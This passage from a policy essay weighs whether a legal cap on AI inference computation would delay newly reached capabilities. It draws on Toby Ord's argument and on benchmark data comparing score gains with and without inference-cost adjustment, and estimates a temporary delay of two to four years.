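The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that if developers reach new levels of ability by using more computation at inference, the first systems to match human experts may be very expensive to run. Only a few copies could then run at once, so their first effects would be smaller than if millions appeared overnight. Government limits on training computation would also fail to cover much of the computation that makes such systems capable.

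His argument supports a cap on inference. If a dangerous level of ability takes a lot of computation per task at first, a FLOP/s cap restricts it most when it is new and people understand it least. If it takes enough computation, not even one copy could run at a useful speed under the cap.

A new level of capability needs much more computation only for a short time. Once one model reaches it, others do so with less computation, and the cap loosens for that level like any other. Suppose a new level starts out needing 32 to 63 times as much computation as an easier one, as in the gap between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. At a loosening rate of 3x a year, it takes about three to four years before the cap allows as many copies as it once did of the easier model. At 5x, it takes a little over two years. The computation needed probably falls faster than average for newly reached levels, which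 would shorten the wait.

Gundlach and colleagues' data also suggest that Ord's premise holds for some abilities more than others. They compared how fast scores rose among the best-value models with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the test. Scores are in log odds, as in their other regressions:

| Test | Yearly gain in score | Yearly gain at constant cost | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
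| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
| AIME | 2.6 | 2.2 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |

About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on inference, but most of the progress on AIME did not. The SWE-bench Verified figures add little because they come from 13 data points and have large errors. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding may have benefited more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This raises scores without directly raising the cost of each answer.

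Ord and his critics can both be right, because he is describing the day a capability arrives and they are describing the years after it. Unless governments lower it, a cap provides only a temporary delay of two to four years. That delay might be worth having if they used the time to test the new systems or to agree on the next cut.

The delay could be longer if the cap also covered reinforcement learning, in which a model generates an enormous number of attempts, each of which is inference. Gundlach and colleagues expect the cost of this training to rise along with the cost of running the best models on tests. Counting those attempts under the cap would slow the development of new models, including the smaller ones that match old capabilities with less computation, so the cap might loosen more slowly. If the law exempted the attempts as training, only the training cap would limit them, and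 a developer could use a lot of reinforcement learning to produce a model that needs little computation in use.
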